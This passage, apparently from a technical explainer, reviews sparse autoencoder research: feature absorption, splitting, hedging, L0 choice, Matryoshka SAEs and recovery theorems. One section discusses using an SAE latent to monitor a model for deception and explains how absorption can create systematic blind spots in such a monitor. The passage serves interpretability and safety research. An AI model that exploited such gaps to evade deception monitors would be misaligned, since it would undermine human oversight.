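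Their first method, SAE stitching, compares SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information the small SAE lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the small SAE already represented that information, which is now represented twice. These "reconstruction latents" have to replace their counterparts in the small SAE. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them into these two groups by cosine similarity, with a cut-off of 0.7 for SAEs trained on the small language model GPT-2.

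When this method was used to compare an SAE with 768 latents to one with 1,536, it classed 657 of the larger SAE's latents as novel. One of them activated on "make sure" and resembled nothing in the smaller SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so small SAEs do miss features. The larger SAE's other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE's, but with fewer active at once. In ordinary splitting, each of these would resemble one latent in the smaller SAE. Some resembled several, as one would expect if the larger SAE had combined them.

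Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents in one had a close match in another. As with the diagonals in the March experiment, this agreement may only reflect a bias the SAEs share, since the latents change with the size of the dictionary.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To see whether latents break down into simpler parts, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 hidden units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

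This is similar to the check Till proposed for "the" in mathematical prose, but it covers a whole dictionary at once. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Its meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small SAE trained on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with those of the small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

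They then tested whether a latent's meta-latents describe it well enough to identify it. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents and had it pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong answers were random latents from a very large dictionary, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

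The unexplained 45% of the variance matters more. On average, each meta-latent is shared by about 85 latents, so there is no room for a part that belongs to Einstein alone. If GPT-2 has a separate feature for Einstein that points in a similar direction to its features for scientists and Germans, the meta-SAE would find the shared parts and leave the rest as error. Anthropic's account of splitting, in which models pack related features closely together, would also predict shared parts. The result shows that a much smaller dictionary can partly describe the structure many latents have in common, but not that the model builds "Einstein" by adding the parts together. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and did not claim to have found one.

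### Telling composition, absorption and splitting apart

Composition can join unrelated features, such as "red" and "triangle", if they appear together often enough, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply the other, at least most of the time. Absorption also produces a composed latent, such as latent 1085, which carries both "short" and "starts with S". The more important problem is the other latent, which looks like a general detector for words that start with S but misses some words that do.

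Splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 7112 activates on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both, and Chanin and colleagues see no problem with that, though finding and adding up the pieces would be hard if there were a few hundred. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because a latent for punctuation can split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks until none is left for punctuation in general, even though the model may well use that general feature.

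Measurements don't always separate composition from absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) scores composition by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging the results. Full absorption also raises this score, because a merged latent has a similarity of about 0.71 with its parent's latent. The score would also have missed the composed latents in the March 2024 experiment, since they are no more similar to each other than the true features are.

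*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense, to mean that a parent feature (such as "fruit") and its children ("apple", "banana" and "pear") collapse into one shared direction. The SAE then loses the specific features, whereas in Chanin's case the general one becomes unreliable.

### Using a latent as a detector

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that activates on deceptive text and wants to use it to monitor a model. The usual check is to read the passages on which the latent activates most strongly. This shows whether it activates for the right reasons, but absorbed cases never appear among those passages. To find them, the researcher would need a separate collection of deceptive text and would have to look for examples on which the latent is inactive. But deceptive text can't be identified by a simple lookup, as a word's first letter can.

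The misses are also systematic. Latent 6510 fails on "short" because of the word itself, so it will fail on it the next time too. In Till's example, the general deception latent could miss all deception in exams, however many examples the monitor checks.

Absorption may also make it harder to change a model's behaviour through a single latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this often worked, but results varied widely around the average, with some tokens changing completely and others not at all. They did not trace the failures to absorption, but absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off latent 6510 can't remove an S direction that latent 1085 supplies.

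The information isn't lost from the SAE as a whole, so a classifier that reads many latents can avoid some of these gaps. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B, a larger Google model. On most datasets the SAE probes did about as well or slightly worse. They improved some scores in a setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. The comparison didn't test single latents, so it doesn't show how large the gaps in a single deception latent would be. A probe also needs labelled examples of deception, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they might find such features without labels.

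## When do autoencoders recover true features, and how far can they be trusted?

In toy models, recovery depends heavily on the number of latents and the L0, both of which researchers choose before training. The right values depend on how many features the model has and how many are active at once, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

### Too many latents, or too few

In December 2024, David Chanin, lead author of the absorption paper, and Demian Till published *Broken Latents*, which describes toy experiments on SAEs of the wrong width. In one, four features with perpendicular directions occurred independently, each in 20% of inputs and always at size 1. The SAE had eight latents. It learned one latent for each feature. Of the four spare latents, two stopped activating, one duplicated an existing latent, and one combined features 0 and 1. When both features were present,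 only the combined latent was active.

Features 0 and 1 occurred together by chance, in 4% of inputs. That was enough for the SAE to learn their combination, because a spare latent adds nothing to the loss and the combination lowers the L1 penalty, as in Till's example. Still, four features form six pairs and the SAE had four spare latents, so training left most of the possible reductions in this penalty unused.

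An SAE with too few latents has a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that it mixes correlated features together in its latents. In their simplest case, an SAE had one latent for two features. Feature 1 appeared in 25% of inputs, and feature 2 appeared in a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent pointed mainly along feature 1, with a component along feature 2 about a quarter as large.

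A short calculation reproduces that figure. Let the latent's direction lean away from feature 1 and towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, and suppose the encoder always chooses the best activation. Feature 1 appears alone in 20% of inputs and with feature 2 in 5%, so the average squared error is

$$0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is 0.05 if the latent points exactly along feature 1. It falls to about 0.038 if the latent tilts 13 degrees towards feature 2, so that its feature 2 component is 0.24 times its feature 1 component. The reconstruction term alone can cause hedging, whereas absorption comes from the pressure towards sparsity. A stronger L1 penalty did not help in this case.

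When the two features were correlated but each could appear alone, an SAE with two latents recovered both, even with a weak L1 penalty. Correlation alone therefore doesn't prevent recovery. But having as many latents as features doesn't guarantee recovery, since a parent and child feature still produce absorption at that width.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift away from that feature. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. The effect fell steeply as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheet links most strongly changed an existing latent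 for "rel", the HTML attribute those links use.

### The wrong L0

Setting L0 too low creates a similar shortage, this time of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used batch TopK SAEs, which let the researcher set L0 directly. Their data had five features, with two active on average, and feature 0 tended to appear with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. When feature 0 was instead less likely to appear with the others, the component was negative.

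An SAE with too few active latents can't represent every feature present. It reduces its reconstruction error by adding to each latent a positive component of features that usually occur with the latent's own feature, and a negative component of features that usually don't. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

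A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. The SAE recovered all of them at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct and others were mixtures, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that contained the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

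Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a way to identify the right L0 without knowing the true features. If latents mix many features, their decoder directions will overlap with typical activations even when the latents should be inactive. In the toy model, this overlap was smallest at an L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also classified labelled concepts best when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one in which the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short".

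Good classification doesn't prove that an autoencoder has recovered the true features, so an L0 of 200 is only an informed estimate. There may also be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed cleaner and others more mixed. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), even when the features are known, the L0 that gives the best decoder directions differs from the one at which latents activate in the right cases.

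### Tied weights and nested dictionaries

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder directions of the parent's latent to differ. A tied SAE uses the same weights for both, so absorption can't occur, and in the first toy tests it recovered both the parent and child features. In the experiment with four independent features and eight latents, the tied SAE learned the four features and the other four latents died.

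Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B nevertheless showed absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents* suggests that this happens because an SAE trained on a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features. The post reproduced the problem with 20 features and five latents. When the features were independent, the tied SAE recovered the five that contributed most to the reconstruction. When feature 12 occurred with features 5 and 7, the latents for 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12.

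All five latents were still perpendicular to one another, so Till's earlier proposal to penalise overlapping directions would not have helped. Tying the weights wouldn't rule out the diagonals in the March 2024 experiment either, because an encoder that reuses the four diagonal directions reconstructs every point exactly.

The post also tested another fix, a penalty aimed at weak activations, because a mixed latent activates strongly for its main feature and weakly for the one mixed into it. The penalty recovered the true features in the toy model, but the authors could not get it to work well on language models. They suspected that strong and weak activations overlap too much there to be told apart.

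Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B, train several nested dictionaries at once. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If a "starts with S" latent in the smallest dictionary ignored "short", that dictionary would reconstruct "short" badly, because the more specific latent that could compensate belongs to a later group. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a batch TopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

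The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, however, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with one parent feature, three child features and an inner dictionary of a single latent. Hedging added positive components of the children to the parent's latent. Absorption adds negative components to the latent's encoder, so the researchers reduced the inner dictionary's weight in the loss until the two effects nearly cancelled. This worked when the children were equally common, but no single weight worked for all the children when their frequencies were very different. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

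### Good scores without recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs with the correct width and L0, and most still recovered few of the true features. The synthetic data had 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. On this data, Batch TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which learn an activation threshold for each latent) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%.

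When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The batch TopK SAE had a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the failures came from the other designs or their training.

The researchers then tested whether the usual scores would reveal such a failure in a language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while restricting what each could learn. One kept its random decoder directions fixed, and another its random encoder directions. A third, the "soft-frozen" SAE, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for batch TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the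 single best latent classifies a concept (0.5 is chance), and editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact without disturbing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as accurate as those of the fully trained SAE's latents (0.88 versus 0.90). High scores for interpretability or editing are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered true features.

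The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. The "short" latent supplied the S direction with a similarity of only 0.12. The SAEs with truly fixed directions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Across the models and layers tested, full training gave significantly better probing scores in 21 of 30 comparisons and better editing scores in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment of SAEs.

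### A yellow shovel

If latents correspond to separate properties, describing a shovel as yellow should add latents for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that sufficiently wide SAEs behave roughly this way on synthetic data. They then tested language models with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each, and recorded the latents active at the noun. When adjectives were added, typically 20–60% of the latents active for the noun alone switched off.

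Absorption could explain some of this, since a latent for yellow shovels might replace a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. The model may also process the noun differently after an adjective. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so some of the information may have been used already or moved elsewhere. Some latents should switch off, such as one that responds to a noun directly after "a". Without knowing the true features, we can't use the experiment to separate correct changes from errors. It does show that the active latents are not a simple list of an object's properties.

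### The case for recovery

The strongest recent evidence for recovery comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features and prove that a suitably sparse dictionary, even one much too small, recovers the most common features first. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

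$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the second most common feature is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

If the theory is right, features found by small SAEs should persist in larger ones. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%.

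A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features would barely pass, because its similarity to each is 0.71. Persistence is therefore good evidence that SAEs find stable structure, but weaker evidence that each stable direction is a single feature.

The theory also predicts that parent features lost to splitting should return in larger SAEs. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent activated on every "ah" word but only 24–39% of the words in each of the other groups, which had gained latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared and activated on at least 93% of the words in each group.

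Width may not be the cause, because the researchers also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they used 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. This supports the conclusion of *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 distorts features, and suggests that some splitting is avoidable.

The evidence for and against recovery conflicts less than it appears to. In the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, as would be predicted by Peng and colleagues, who also used TopK SAEs, the type that did best in that test. The failures with equally common features are harder to reconcile with their theorem, but it assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. The failing SAEs did not meet this condition, because an ideal dictionary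 could have reconstructed those data perfectly and they were far from doing so.

### Why the March 2024 model falls outside the theorem

The theorem makes several assumptions. Each input has $K$ active features, and the dictionary may use up to $K$ latents to describe it. Every feature must sometimes appear without each of the others, and the sizes of the active features must vary freely. The feature directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, must also satisfy

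$$\|Av\| \geq \gamma\|v\|$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This prevents different sparse combinations of features from producing the same activation.

The March 2024 data with independent amplitudes meet the conditions on how features occur, with $K = 2$. The directions fail the last condition because $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in opposite directions and cancel. The activation $(0.5, 0)$ could come from $x_1$ at size 0.5, or from $x_1$ at 0.8 together with $x_2$ at 0.3. The data never contain the second combination, but the condition still covers it. The condition requires all four directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in two dimensions.

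Because of this failure, the theorem's objective, which is reconstruction error with a limit on active latents and no L1 penalty, can't distinguish the diagonals from the true axes in the March model. Both reconstruct every point perfectly with two latents. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem also doesn't show that autoencoders will recover the true features of language models that store mutually exclusive features as opposites.

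Another proof covers conditions closer to those of the March model. Dorrell cites a 2026 result by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The March model's directions meet the dot-product condition, but its features were not extremely sparse, since each was present in half of the inputs.

For parent and child features, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which guarantees latents that activate in the right cases but not the right decoder directions. The result also allows the child's magnitude to exceed the parent's. When it does, full absorption would require the parent's latent to have a negative activation, which an SAE can't produce. This problem never arose in the toy model of absorption because parent and child always had the same magnitude.

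### What faithfulness requires beyond reconstruction

Where the true features are known, researchers can check directions and activations separately. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, pairs latents with features one to one and averages their cosine similarities. Like the Conjecture researchers' score, this average leaves out surplus latents, such as the composed one in *Broken Latents*, so the benchmark also measures how many latents track different features. Both measures can miss absorption, because the parent's decoder direction stays correct. Detecting it requires comparing when the latent activates with when the feature is present.

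A faithful dictionary also needs a unique way to describe each model activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this depends on conditions such as low overlap between directions, and that researchers know little about whether trained SAEs meet them. Even with the right dictionary, a one-layer encoder may be too simple to find the right feature activations.

These checks need substitutes in a language model. Persistence across widths and a clear advantage over random baselines both help, but neither shows that the model uses a particular direction. Editing successfully with many latents doesn't show this for any one of them, because a group of mixed latents can jointly contain the right direction. The first-letter experiments came closer because they combined labelled examples with an ablation test of the direction itself.
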